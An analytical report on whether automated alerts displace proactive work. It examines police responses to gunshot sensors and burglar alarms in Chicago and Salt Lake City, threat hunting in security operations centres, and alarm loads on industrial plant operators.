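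Departments can reduce this conflict by ranking alerts instead of sending officers to all of them immediately. Chicago's data for January to September 2024, shortly before the city shut the system down, show how much police time this could save. VerBruggen counts more than 33,000 alerts, of which about 25,000 had no matching 911 call. Officers gave aid to a gunshot victim after 160 alerts, and residents had called about all but eight of those incidents. Incidents without a call accounted for about 100 of the 500 arrests and 100 of the 500 guns recovered.

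If each alert without a call took 20 minutes and 3.35 officers, the total was nearly 28,000 officer-hours. Giving these alerts a lower priority would not save all of those hours, since officers would still visit eventually, but they could go between emergencies instead of making an emergency wait. The eight victims are also not a trivial number, and alerts mattered most for them because nobody called 911.

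Durham's evaluators suggested a compromise in which alerts for only one or two shots, with no 911 call, would drop to the lowest of three priorities. Police in Columbus, Ohio, treat alerts as second priority but move one to the top if a caller reports that somebody has been shot. The drawback is that officers don't hurry to a victim until someone calls, which gives up the head start that averaged 93 seconds in Kansas City.

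## What happens when police stop answering automated alerts

Giving an alert lower priority only postpones the visit. Salt Lake City stopped sending police to most burglar alarms in December 2000, and Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. If alerts displace proactive work, both police departments should have gained time for it. The published evidence mostly concerns how quickly officers reached other callers, so it is a better test of whether alerts delay responses to those callers than of whether they displace proactive work.

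### How verified response works

A burglar alarm signals a private monitoring station, where staff phone the building. If nobody answers, or the person who answers doesn't know the code, the station calls the police. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94 to 99% of the resulting police visits in the United States are for false alarms. Typical causes are faulty sensors and people who enter without punching in the right code. Two officers usually spend about 20 minutes on each visit. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that solving the false alarm problem would free the equivalent of 35,000 American police officers.

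Under verified response, police come only after someone has confirmed signs of a break-in, in person or by camera. Usually the alarm company sends a private guard, who looks for an open door or broken window and calls the police if there is one. The alarm's owner, rather than the police, pays for this check. Police still answer alarms that people set off themselves, such as panic buttons.

Salt Lake City had already tried fining alarm owners $100 for each false alarm from the fifth onwards, under a 1994 ordinance. False alarms fell by 16% in the first year but rose by 13% in the next, leaving them about 5% below their original level. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution*, a 2001 submission for a policing award, reports that officers answered 8,213 alarms in 1999, of which 23 justified a police report. Alarms made up 12% of dispatched calls. Because police gave them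 low priority, officers took 40 minutes on average to arrive, and by then most burglars would have left.

### The hours Salt Lake City saved

Police in Salt Lake City answered 9,439 alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001, down 90%. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*, a later summary, puts the first year's saving at 8,482 officer-hours. This looks like an estimate. The department assumed that two officers spent half an hour on each alarm, or one officer-hour, and officers made about 8,500 fewer visits. If visits took 20 minutes, the saving would be about 5,700 officer-hours.

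Neither document counts the patrols or other proactive tasks that officers did with the time. The summary says only that the hours "could then be redirected to other police priorities". The closest thing to a count is a watch commander's remark, in the award submission, that the ordinance had returned more patrol hours and done more to reduce the backlog of calls than anything in the past 15 years. Some of the time therefore probably went to people already waiting for the police, as the displacement view would predict.

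Salt Lake City's patrol force also shrank, so the city is an imperfect test of that view. City budgets cited by Blackstone and colleagues list 239 patrol officers in 2000 and 198 in 2001. The police department said the time saved on alarms equaled about five full-time officers, so the city lost roughly eight times as much patrol capacity as it gained. Unless other calls fell sharply, patrol officers had less time for proactive work in 2001 than before the ordinance, though they would have had even less without it.

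### Whether other callers benefited

The response times below run from dispatch to arrival. Priority 1 calls are emergencies in progress.

| Year | Alarm visits | Priority 1 response (min:sec) | Priority 2 response (min:sec) | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 9:02 | 10:09 | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 12:04 | 11:54 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 11:12 | 11:02 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 5:32 | 8:42 | 2,512 |
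| 2003 | 658 | 4:05 | 8:37 | 2,350 |
| 2016 | 350 | 6:08 | 8:13 | 1,727 |

Blackstone and colleagues see this as evidence that false alarms had been slowing police down. Nearly all the alarm visits stopped in the first year, but Priority 1 response times fell by only 52 seconds that year. They then halved in 2002, when the number of alarm visits hardly changed. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department took a while to adapt its planning. But Salt Lake City also hosted the Winter Olympics in 2002, and the region widened or rebuilt three motorways around that time.

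Response times improved most for emergencies, which is surprising because alarms had low priority and should mainly have delayed other low-priority calls. The gain seems to come from shorter trips rather than shorter waits for a free officer. Measured from the moment the call came in, Priority 1 responses took 20 minutes 12 seconds in 2000 and 12 minutes 54 seconds in 2008. Subtracting the time from dispatch to arrival leaves a wait of about eight minutes before dispatch in both years. This assumes that the two sets of figures cover the same calls. More free cars could shorten trips, because one is more likely to be nearby, but so could better roads and the satellite navigation that police cars carried from 2007.

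The police department's own figures differ, which adds to the doubt. According to the 2001 submission, response times for high-priority calls fell from five minutes to three, but according to the later summary, they improved by nearly one minute.

Blackstone and colleagues estimated the effect on burglary using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other cities chosen to resemble Salt Lake City before the change. They used the control's later record to estimate what would have happened without the ordinance. Only nine other cities could supply at least ten years of alarm data. For burglary, the best match was about 41% Evansville, Indiana, 27% Stockton, California, and 24% Orlando, Florida, with small shares of three others. The comparison suggests that the ordinance cut alarm visits by 87% and burglaries by 26%, or 560 a year.

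The estimate for alarm visits is convincing because the fall was immediate and very large. The burglary estimate is much weaker. Salt Lake City averaged 2,074 burglaries a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4% fewer than in 2000. Most of the estimated 26% reduction therefore comes from the model's prediction that burglaries would otherwise have risen by about a fifth. A more conventional method gave reductions of 7 to 23%. Blackstone and colleagues do not claim causation, and they attribute the fall mainly to faster responses and private guards, so even a correct estimate would not show that officers did more preventive work.

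### Results in other cities

Results varied widely among other cities that adopted verified response. Over two years, false alarms reported to police fell by 97% in Milwaukee and 89% in Burien, Washington. They fell by 24% in Breckenridge, 16% in Lakewood, 8% in Aurora and 7% in Broomfield, all in Colorado. In Dallas, they fell by 45% after one year.

A senior police official in Broomfield told Blackstone and colleagues that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms outside busy periods. The official said the city had enough officers and wanted them to build good relations with residents. Officers with spare time kept visiting alarms even though the rule no longer required it. This fits the supervision view, and it means that cancelling the alarms would have freed little time that officers needed for other work.

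Alarm companies lobbied hard against the policy. In Salt Lake City, the number of new alarm permits was 62% lower in the five years after the ordinance than in the five years before. Bill LaRochelle, who worked for an alarm company, made the industry's case in *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2006). In an industry-funded survey, 65% of the city's voters thought police should answer alarms without waiting for someone to verify a crime. Property crimes in the city rose from 15,530 in 2000 to 15,859 in 2005, while property crime fell nationally. LaRochelle also wrote that the police were "no less overworked", but gave no workload figures.

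The crime figures count against the claim that the freed hours would reduce crime, but they don't show that the policy failed to free hours. LaRochelle proposed instead that monitoring stations phone a second number, such as the owner's mobile, before calling the police. LaRochelle credited this and similar measures with cutting false alarms by up to 70% in some cities, which would save police much of the same time without sending guards.

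### Fifteen years later

About fifteen years after the ordinance, patrol officers in Salt Lake City had little time for anything but calls. *Hours-long response times plaguing Salt Lake City Police Department*, an investigation by the local broadcaster KSL, found that callers reporting a theft could wait two or three hours and that police took more than five hours to respond to one report of a suspicious vehicle. The president of the police association said officers ran "from call to call to call to call". The new chief, Mike Brown, wanted enough staff for patrol officers to spend 30% of their shifts on proactive work.

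By then police were answering only about one alarm a day, so alarms could not have been the cause. KSL blamed the way the department used its staff. Only about 125 officers, or 30% of the force, worked on patrol, and an average shift had 18 to 20 of them for the whole city. The alarm ordinance was still saving time, because officers would otherwise have had thousands of alarms to check as well. But managers had not reserved that time for proactive work, and over the years other calls and a smaller patrol division used it up.

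### Chicago switches off its sensors

Chicago's gunshot alerts went to the front of the queue, so switching them off should have directly helped other emergency callers. Mayor Brandon Johnson let the ShotSpotter contract end on 22 September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project, led by the sociologist Rob Vargas, published the website *Chicago After Shotspotter* in May 2026. It compares response times in police beats, the small areas that make up a district, for Priority 1 calls that did not involve gunshots. The table shows how many minutes faster police responded.

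| Periods compared | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and six months after the shutdown | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

Johnson cited the 4.2 minutes in defence of the shutdown. But beats without sensors also improved, so the shutdown could account for at most the difference between the two groups. In the study of their introduction, the sensors added 103 seconds (1.7 minutes) to the time officers took to arrive. Both differences in the table are close to that, as one would expect if removing the alerts simply reversed the delay.

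One of several objections from SoundThinking, the vendor, is that the six months before the shutdown were spring and summer, while the six months after were autumn and winter, when there are fewer emergencies. Subtracting the improvement in other beats would remove this seasonal effect only if it were equal in both groups, and emergencies probably fall more in violent areas. The company's monthly breakdown supports the objection. Average response times in the two groups stayed within 0.7 minutes of each other from July to November 2024, although the sensors were shut off in September. The former sensor beats did not become more than two minutes faster than the others until December. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, the difference should have appeared in October.

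Comparing the same months in different years largely resolves the objection about the seasons. With this comparison, the gap between the groups shrinks by nearly half but does not disappear. SoundThinking had predicted an effect near zero and complained that the project had not made such a comparison, but the project's website now includes one.

The year-on-year figures do not resolve the objection about comparison areas, because the city had put sensors in its most violent districts, and those districts changed in other ways. Violent crime in the former sensor beats fell by 11.3% between the same two periods, and homicides fell by 32.1%. Fewer shootings and assaults would free officers to reach other callers sooner, with or without sensors. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that responses in six beats of the 10th Ward, on the Southeast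 Side, became 8.5 minutes faster on average. That is five times the delay the sensors had apparently caused, so something else must have contributed there.

A better test would compare callers at different times of day. Most alerts arrived in the evening and at night, so if the shutdown caused the improvement, callers at those hours should have gained far more than callers in the morning.

SoundThinking also objects that the project left out gunshot calls. Vargas excluded them because the city's records did not always distinguish sensor alerts from 911 calls about gunfire. That makes sense for testing whether alerts had delayed other callers, but it means the analysis cannot show whether people with gunshot wounds waited longer once the sensors were off. A full account of the shutdown would have to include those calls.

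Some of the best evidence on those victims comes from the years before the shutdown. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a working paper that compared shootings on either side of sensor boundaries, using data on more than 41,000 victims from 2010 to September 2024. The researchers estimate that the sensors prevented about 49 deaths a year, fewer than the 85 in the earlier newspaper analysis. The difference between the two sides could be due to chance, and they calculate that they would need about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the question by standard methods. They argue that the system was still probably worth its $9 million a year, since the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million.

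### Size of the load and gaps in the records

City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) questions whether there were enough alerts to matter. In 2024, police received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without an accompanying 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls. Those alerts added 4 to 10% to the citywide emergency load, and more in districts with sensors. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of large effects, but the alerts could still have delayed responses by a minute or two where officers were already busy.

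According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026), officers recorded when they arrived on only 56.6% of dispatched calls in 2024 and 59.6% in 2025. If recorded response times averaged 15 minutes in 2024, and the additional ones recorded in 2025 averaged five, the average would drop by half a minute even if nobody arrived any sooner. Better record-keeping could explain the difference between the two groups only if it had improved much more in the former sensor beats.

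Vargas has become more careful about the cause. In May Vargas told WTTW News it was clear that ShotSpotter had sent officers on "wild goose chases". In June Vargas told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. Vargas had promised a causal analysis for August, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. The UChicago Justice Project's page *After ShotSpotter* lists data and code for the May study and slides from the testimony, but no causal analysis.

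### Proactive time in Chicago

If the shutdown did speed up responses, officers must have spent some of the time they saved on other callers. It is harder to say whether they also did more proactive work. The closest figures come from the Chicago Police Department's *Workforce Allocation Study*, for which consultants analysed 2024 dispatch records. It counts all uncommitted time as proactive time. About 40% of patrol officers' time was uncommitted across the department, but the share was closer to 30% in peak daytime hours and lower in the busiest districts. The city would need 270 more officers to bring every district up to 40% without taking officers from any of them.

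The sensors were running for almost nine months of 2024, so these figures mostly describe the city with alerts. Repeating the analysis for 2025 would show whether uncommitted time rose more in the 12 districts that had lost their sensors. The rise would probably be small, because alerts had taken about six officer-hours a day in each of those districts, less than one officer's shift. Even if officers had spent all of that time on hot-spot patrols, a dispatch log that misses two arrivals in five might not show the change.

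Chicago may soon provide a better test. In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72% of voters supported bringing back gunshot detection, and the mayor's office was preparing to try new sensors in six districts, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city council then ordered officials to award a contract within 30 days or explain the delay in writing, according to FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. The police also planned to introduce a dispatch system that autumn, which would record arrivals automatically. If the new system runs for some months before the sensors go live, researchers will have reliable response times from before and after. To measure proactive work, the department would also have to log officers' self-started patrols from the beginning, both in the six districts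 and in similar ones without sensors.

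## Alerts and threat hunting in security operations

Analysts in a security operations centre can leave an alert unread, and usually nobody is waiting for an answer, whereas police dispatchers eventually have to send someone to a gunshot alert, even a low-priority one. More alerts may therefore lead to more unread alerts rather than less threat hunting. Most of the evidence on which happens comes from surveys of security staff, and nearly all of it consists of opinions and estimates rather than logged hours.

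### From an alert to a hunt

Rao reconstructs an intrusion at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from the company's own investigation. The attackers used credentials that had been stolen in an earlier breach at Okta and that Cloudflare had not replaced. They logged in to a server that held internal documents, read support tickets, created a user account with high privileges so they could return, installed remote-control software and downloaded source code. An alert revealed the intrusion in November 2023, nearly a month after it began.

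Detection begins with software on each laptop and server, which compares activity with a database of rules and can send matches to a central log system. During triage, an analyst decides whether a match deserves more time. During investigation, the analyst traces events backwards to find how the attacker got in, and forwards to find what else they reached. If the Cloudflare alert had concerned the remote-control software, tracing backwards would have led to the stolen credentials, and tracing forwards would have led to the new account and the source code. The analyst then escalates the case to senior staff or incident responders, who shut down accounts and remove the software, as Cloudflare's team did.

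A hunter could have started during the month before the alert, for example by listing every new account with high privileges and asking who had created it. This kind of search is useful because rules can miss intrusions. Rao cites a 2023 study in which attackers could evade nearly half of the detection rules it examined by making simple changes. Many intruders also "live off the land", using the organisation's own administrative tools. According to Help Net Security's *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem* (2026), most hunters who answered a recent survey had seen state-backed attackers do this. A rule that flagged every use of those tools would also flag the IT department's legitimate work.

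Another kind of proactive work is tuning detection rules so that they raise fewer false alerts or catch something new. A hunter who finds an intruder can also turn the search into a rule. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey*, mentions an argument that a team with the logs to hunt in might do better to write rules that search them automatically. Doing so improves coverage, but each new rule adds alerts.

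Alert tuning seems to be falling behind. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them more than 80% of the time rose from 13% to 20%. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the survey, and the vendor Rapid7 sponsored it. The survey had about 300 respondents, judging by the 51 from banking and finance who made up 17% of the total.

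Lemon concludes that organisations have widened their detection coverage faster than they have tuned it. That fits the feedback loop in which a busy team puts off adjusting its detectors and so receives more false alerts. But Lemon did not ask whether the busiest teams tuned least, and the false alerts may also come from vendors' detection rules. Vendors supplied rules to 73% of respondents, up from 59%, and a rule written for every customer will often misfire on one customer's network. Only 43% of respondents tracked their false-positive rate, so many teams could not tell whether tuning had helped.

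### How a centre divides its staff

In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley 2025), the typical security operations centre has ten full-time staff. Its core functions are triage, detection and incident response, and its supporting functions include threat hunting, threat intelligence and vulnerability management. Elastic, a vendor, sponsored the survey, which had about 450 respondents, judging by its published percentages.

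Most centres (79%) operate around the clock, so a team of ten has to be split across shifts. At 40 hours a week, ten people supply 400 hours, or 340 if leave, illness and training take 15%. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times takes 336 hours. A centre that did this with its own staff would have four hours a week left for threat hunting and all other work, however few alerts arrived.

Some centres avoid the problem by paying another company to monitor alerts at night. An analyst on a quiet shift could also hunt between alerts. But hunting takes experience, and in the three-tier centres that Ndichu and colleagues describe, the most junior analysts do the first sorting of alerts. The analysts with free time may therefore not yet be able to hunt.

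The following year's survey, sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai, covered 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 senior security executives. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that at least 94% of centres reported each activity on the list, from triage to simulated attacks. Since nearly all centres report hunting for threats, Crowley writes that the question is "whether anyone is actually hunting".

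Managers give hunters little direction. About 22% of respondents said their centre ranked its hunts formally, using its own guidelines and threat intelligence. Another 20% left the choice to individual analysts, 17% reacted to news of threats as it came in, and 16% did not prioritise hunts at all. Similarly, supervisors in the Baltimore patrol study rarely told officers how to use their free time. Neither finding shows how many hours people worked.

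The number of incidents handled is also the wrong measure for centres that want more hunting. Incident handling has been the top reported measure for ten years. About 150 people answered the survey's questions on metrics, and 70% of them used this number, which was also the measure they most often used to set budgets. Closing tickets raises it, but a week of hunting that finds the network clean does not. A police department that rewards officers for being available for the next call creates a similar incentive.

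Evidence from hunts nonetheless triggers a response at 63% of centres, compared with 86% for alerts from laptops and servers and 77% for reports from users. These are shares of centres, not of incidents, so a centre that found one intruder by hunting and handled a thousand alerts would count equally towards the hunting and alert figures.

A lack of skilled staff was the top operational challenge in the 2026 survey, though only 14% of respondents named it. Among executives, 59% said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping people in the centre, compared with 32% of practitioners. When Crowley asked what worked best to retain staff, meaningful work came first, at 26%, and money fourth, at 14%. If analysts find hunting more meaningful than closing alerts, a centre that drops hunting could lose the people it needs to resume it, although the survey did not test this.

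### What hunting teams say holds them back

SANS runs a separate annual survey of threat hunting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find* reports that the 2026 edition had 500 respondents in North America, Europe, Latin America and Asia. GovEvents' *Dropzone AI* lists Dropzone AI, a security company, among the sponsors of the survey's launch event. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, sponsored the 2025 edition.

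| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier | 50% | 61% | 45% |
| Follow a formally defined hunting method | 51% | 46% | 37% |
| Hunt by ad hoc methods | 35% | 38% | 39% |
| Formally measure whether hunting works | 64% | 51% | 40% |

Of the figures in these surveys, the one on staffing comes closest to testing displacement. In the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Lemon writes that skills shortages lead teams to run fewer hunts and to rely on whoever is available instead of the person best placed to plan the search. Help Net Security describes the same pattern, in which a short-handed team runs whatever hunt its free analyst can handle that week. So proactive work gets the leftover time, as the displacement view holds, and is also done by whichever analysts are free. A centre could therefore record as many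 hunting hours as before and find fewer intruders.

But complaints about staffing fell by 16 percentage points from 2025 to 2026, while formal methods and measurement kept declining. If a staff shortage were the main obstacle to hunting, hunting should have improved as the complaints fell. Different people answer each year, so changes of a few points mean little, but the fall in measurement from 64% to 40% is large.

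Neither edition's published list of barriers includes time lost to alerts. In 2026 the most common barrier was the quality or quantity of data, which half of respondents named, up from 41% in 2025 and 34% in 2023. Skilled staff came next, followed by budgets at 42%, a lack of data standards at 39%, limited tools at 37% and poorly defined processes at 36%. Some respondents who chose skilled staff may have meant that theirs were busy with alerts, but the survey did not distinguish this from having nobody who knows how to hunt.

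The data problem weakens both the displacement view and its rivals, because giving hunters more time or directing it better doesn't supply missing logs. Respondents to both editions named cloud systems as the hardest place to hunt. Login records from the organisation's own server and from a cloud provider come in different formats, and Lemon notes that a hunter needs different tools to collect and read each. If the cloud logs were never collected, or were deleted after thirty days, an extra day for hunting would not help the team trace an intruder who arrived two months ago.

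How much alerts crowd out hunting also depends on who does the hunting. In the 2025 edition, dedicated hunting teams carried out the most hunts, followed by incident response teams. A dedicated team loses little time to alerts unless managers reassign its members, so its time is protected in the same way as that of neighbourhood police teams. Responders lack this protection. Crowley found in 2025 that 48% of centres used internal staff who took on incident response as an extra duty when needed. A real intrusion can occupy those people for days, and they can't set it aside. They probably lose more hunting time to a few escalated cases than to the thousands of alerts at the start of the process.

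Some of the time that respondents spent on proactive work in 2025 was not true hunting, which starts with a hypothesis about how an attacker would behave. About 48% of centres in Crowley's survey hunted with partly automated vendor tools, which Crowley says often amounts to searching old data for threats already described. When Crowley asked why teams did not do more sophisticated hunting, the top answer was again a lack of skilled staff, at 16%.

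### When alerts go unread

TechSpective reports on a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average organisation received 4,330 security alerts a day. It had seven staff responsible for the alerts, who investigated 37% of them. Crogl, which sells AI software for security operations, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in finding that teams were overwhelmed.

The figures are inconsistent if "investigated" has its usual meaning. Thirty-seven per cent of 4,330 is about 1,600 alerts. Seven people working eight hours each have 56 hours between them, or about two minutes per alert if they do nothing else. At 15 minutes per alert, Rao's example, they could investigate 224 alerts, or 5%, and investigating 1,600 would take 50 people.

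Several explanations are possible. Staff may count a glance as an investigation, or close a hundred identical alerts at once. Software may handle some of the 37%. A few very large organisations may also raise the average number of alerts without raising the average number of staff much. In any of these cases, a manager can infer almost nothing from the number of alerts about the hours they take. In Chicago, by contrast, each gunshot alert took officers about 20 minutes.

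In a survey by Vectra AI (2026), 63% of alerts went unaddressed. The average number of alerts per day fell 22% in a year, from 3,832 to 2,992, but Techzine reports that the hours spent on triage did not fall.

This is what one would expect if teams read alerts until their time runs out. Suppose a ten-person team sets aside 60 of its 80 daily hours for alerts and spends 20 minutes on each, so it reads 180 a day. If 500 arrive, 320 go unread, and if 600 arrive, 420 go unread, but the team spends 60 hours either way. As long as some alerts go unread, the time left for hunting stays the same whether alerts increase or decrease. Alerts would have to drop below 180 a day to free any time for hunting.

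The same result could have other explanations. Each remaining alert might take longer because the easy ones disappeared. Or staff may have misjudged their hours, since Vectra AI relied on self-reports.

Alerts still take time from proactive work despite the buffer. Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren’t Boosting Resilience* also reports from the survey that 71% of defenders set aside important security tasks at least two days a week. Techzine adds that they did so to manage alerts. In the example, the team could otherwise spend its 60 hours on hunting, so alerts as a whole take a great deal of time from it. But the next hundred alerts take none, so the displacement view can be right that alerts reduce hunting overall and wrong that adding a sensor reduces it further.

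The 71% is weak evidence about hunting. The "important tasks" could be hunting, but could equally be installing software updates or writing reports. Postponing a task on two days also doesn't mean it never gets done.

Only one of these surveys gives a figure for proactive time. ExtraHop (2026), a network monitoring vendor, surveyed security and IT decision-makers and reported that analysts spend 44% of their time on proactive work such as hunting and writing detection rules, which the company presents as too little. For the ten-person team, that would be 35 hours a day. The 44% share is more than three times the 13% of time that police in England and Wales recorded as proactive, although the two categories cover different activities.

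If 44% is roughly correct, alerts have not pushed proactive work out of most centres. However, the decision-makers were estimating how other people spent their days. They may have counted planned hours or the vendor-tool searches that Crowley does not accept as hunting. No survey here recorded the same team's hunting hours before and after its alerts increased.

Security centres would be good places to test whether alerts crowd out proactive work. A new detection rule sometimes floods a team with false alerts for a week or two, and the timing depends on when someone switched the rule on, not on what intruders were doing. A researcher could compare hunting hours before, during and after many such floods. If teams leave the extra alerts unread, hunting hours should stay level. If they try to read everything, hunting hours should fall by about as much as triage hours rise. The researcher would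 need a log of hunting time, which may be hard to find because only 40% of hunting programmes formally measure their results.

### Which intrusions each choice misses

A team that stops hunting to read every alert will miss attacks that no detector caught, but if it keeps hunting while alerts pile up, it will miss attacks that a detector did catch. The precision of the alerts mostly determines which loss is larger.

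Suppose again that hunters find one attack in every 50 hours. Analysts who spend 20 minutes on each alert read 150 alerts in that time, so reading alerts finds more attacks than hunting if more than one alert in 150, or about 0.7%, is real. In the earlier example, where the detector's precision was 8%, a team should read its alerts first. At the 0.01% precision that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large operation, analysts would need more than 3,300 hours to find one attack. Even at two minutes an alert, they would need over 330 hours, and would probably overlook some real attacks at that speed.

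These figures suggest that little is lost by leaving alerts unread, and even less if analysts read the most suspicious ones first, because the rest are then less likely than average to be real. But analysts often choose by severity label, and labels can be wrong. Rao attributes the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target to the difficulty of picking out a real alert among many false ones. The 50 hours is also a guess, and the true figure could as easily be 5,000 for a centre that doesn't measure its hunts.

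Respondents' opinions of hunting do not fill the gap. Help Net Security reports that 11% of respondents in 2026 credited hunting with making their security at least 50% better over the previous twelve months, down from 47% in the 2022 survey. Security has no agreed unit of measurement, so respondents may have meant different things by a 50% improvement. Lemon suspects that the figure fell partly because teams no longer measure.

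ExtraHop asked why organisations had been slow to detect or investigate a critical alert. About 30% of respondents said that alert fatigue had led staff to give the first detection too low a priority. More blamed attackers who hid in encrypted traffic (41%), behaved like legitimate users (38%) or used valid accounts with high privileges (34%). Reading more alerts might have helped in the first case, but the other three involve intruders who are good at not setting off alarms, the kind that threat hunters look for. ExtraHop sells tools for inspecting network traffic, so it has a reason to stress encryption.

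In the same survey, attackers in ransomware cases, where criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, had access for an average of 2.4 weeks. But in about half of cases they had access for three days or less, so a monthly hunt would usually come too late. Reading an alert on the first day might have stopped them.

Slow intrusions are the opposite case. The SolarWinds attackers, who hid in software that thousands of organisations used, went undetected for 14 months, according to Rao. Another group spent nine months inside the US health department's network before anyone noticed. Against intruders this patient, a week-long hunt can be worth far more than a week spent on alerts, and it makes little difference whether the team does it this month or next. For a centre that faces both kinds of attacker, neither hunting nor reading alerts can make up for a lack of the other.

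## Alarms and preventive work in industrial plants

An alarm in a process plant is supposed to mean that the operator must act, whereas a security analyst can leave an alert unread. Two kinds of proactive work are at risk. In the control room, alarms compete with scanning, or watching the process for early signs of trouble. In the maintenance department, breakdowns and sensor warnings compete with planned jobs, such as inspecting pumps before they fail. Most control-room studies measure how well operators handle alarms, not how much they scan. The best-known evidence on maintenance comes from one company, DuPont.

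### Guidance on alarm rates

Plants usually judge their alarm systems against two documents. One is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide first published in 1999, which engineers call EEMUA 191. The other is ISA-18.2, the American standard for process alarms, published in 2009 and updated in 2016. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives EEMUA's original figures, and ISA's are similar.

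| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 | Goal |
| Normal running | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| First ten minutes of an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the goal is based on the ten minutes an operator is expected to take, on average, to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover before being ready for the next alarm. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes a similar rationale from ISA-18.2, based on the time needed to detect, diagnose, respond and check. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the numbers come largely from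 committee members' practical experience.

If each alarm took ten minutes of undivided attention, operators would have no time for scanning at the target rate and could not handle two alarms in ten minutes. The guidance makes more sense if operators spend much of the ten minutes waiting for a temperature or level to respond, because they can look at other readings meanwhile. It therefore gives the number of alarms an operator can keep up with, but not how much scanning an operator can do at that rate.

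Many plants exceed the recommended rates. A survey of 37 operator consoles, cited by Chemical Processing, found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes during normal operation and a median of 1.77. A study for HSE, the British safety regulator, found a rate of five per ten minutes.

Operators pay more attention to some of these alarms than to others. *Make some Alarming Moves* (Stauffer et al.) describes a 20-minute sample from a control room in which eight new alarms arrived. The operators acknowledged all eight but acted on only two, and they ignored 12 older alarms that were still showing. Acknowledging an alarm can take seconds, so a high alarm rate need not take up much of a shift, and alert fatigue may be the greater risk.

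### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The usual target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day. Floods tend to follow a fault, because one fault can push dozens of connected readings past their limits.

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the connected units during the morning but kept trying to run the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until it reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe there broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped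 and exploded, some five hours after the disruption began.

Two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes because it made the operators' response less effective. It also lists control screens that gave no overview of the process. With an overview, the operators might have noticed that more liquid was entering one part of the plant than leaving it.

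The accident is the clearest case of alarms drawing attention away from the state of the process, but alarms were only part of the problem. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running. An emergency also doesn't show how alarms affect scanning on an ordinary day, when operators have more time and fewer alarms.

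HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where the everyday alarm load mattered more than alarm floods. Explosions there in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes. That is close to the average in the survey of 37 consoles. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, so the flood lasted about 12 hours.

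### What operators do at higher alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test the guidance. In one phase, described in Uhack (2010), *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, 39 student volunteers worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. They faced 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, listed either by time or by priority. Their response times were about the same at every rate up to ten alarms, but much longer at 20. At 20, they did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*.

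The university then tested working refinery operators and pipeline controllers in one-hour sessions at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. As the guidance recommends, 80% of the alarms were low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Participants averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a queue built up. The operators and controllers kept their response times for high- and medium-priority alarms about the same by spending less time on low-priority ones.

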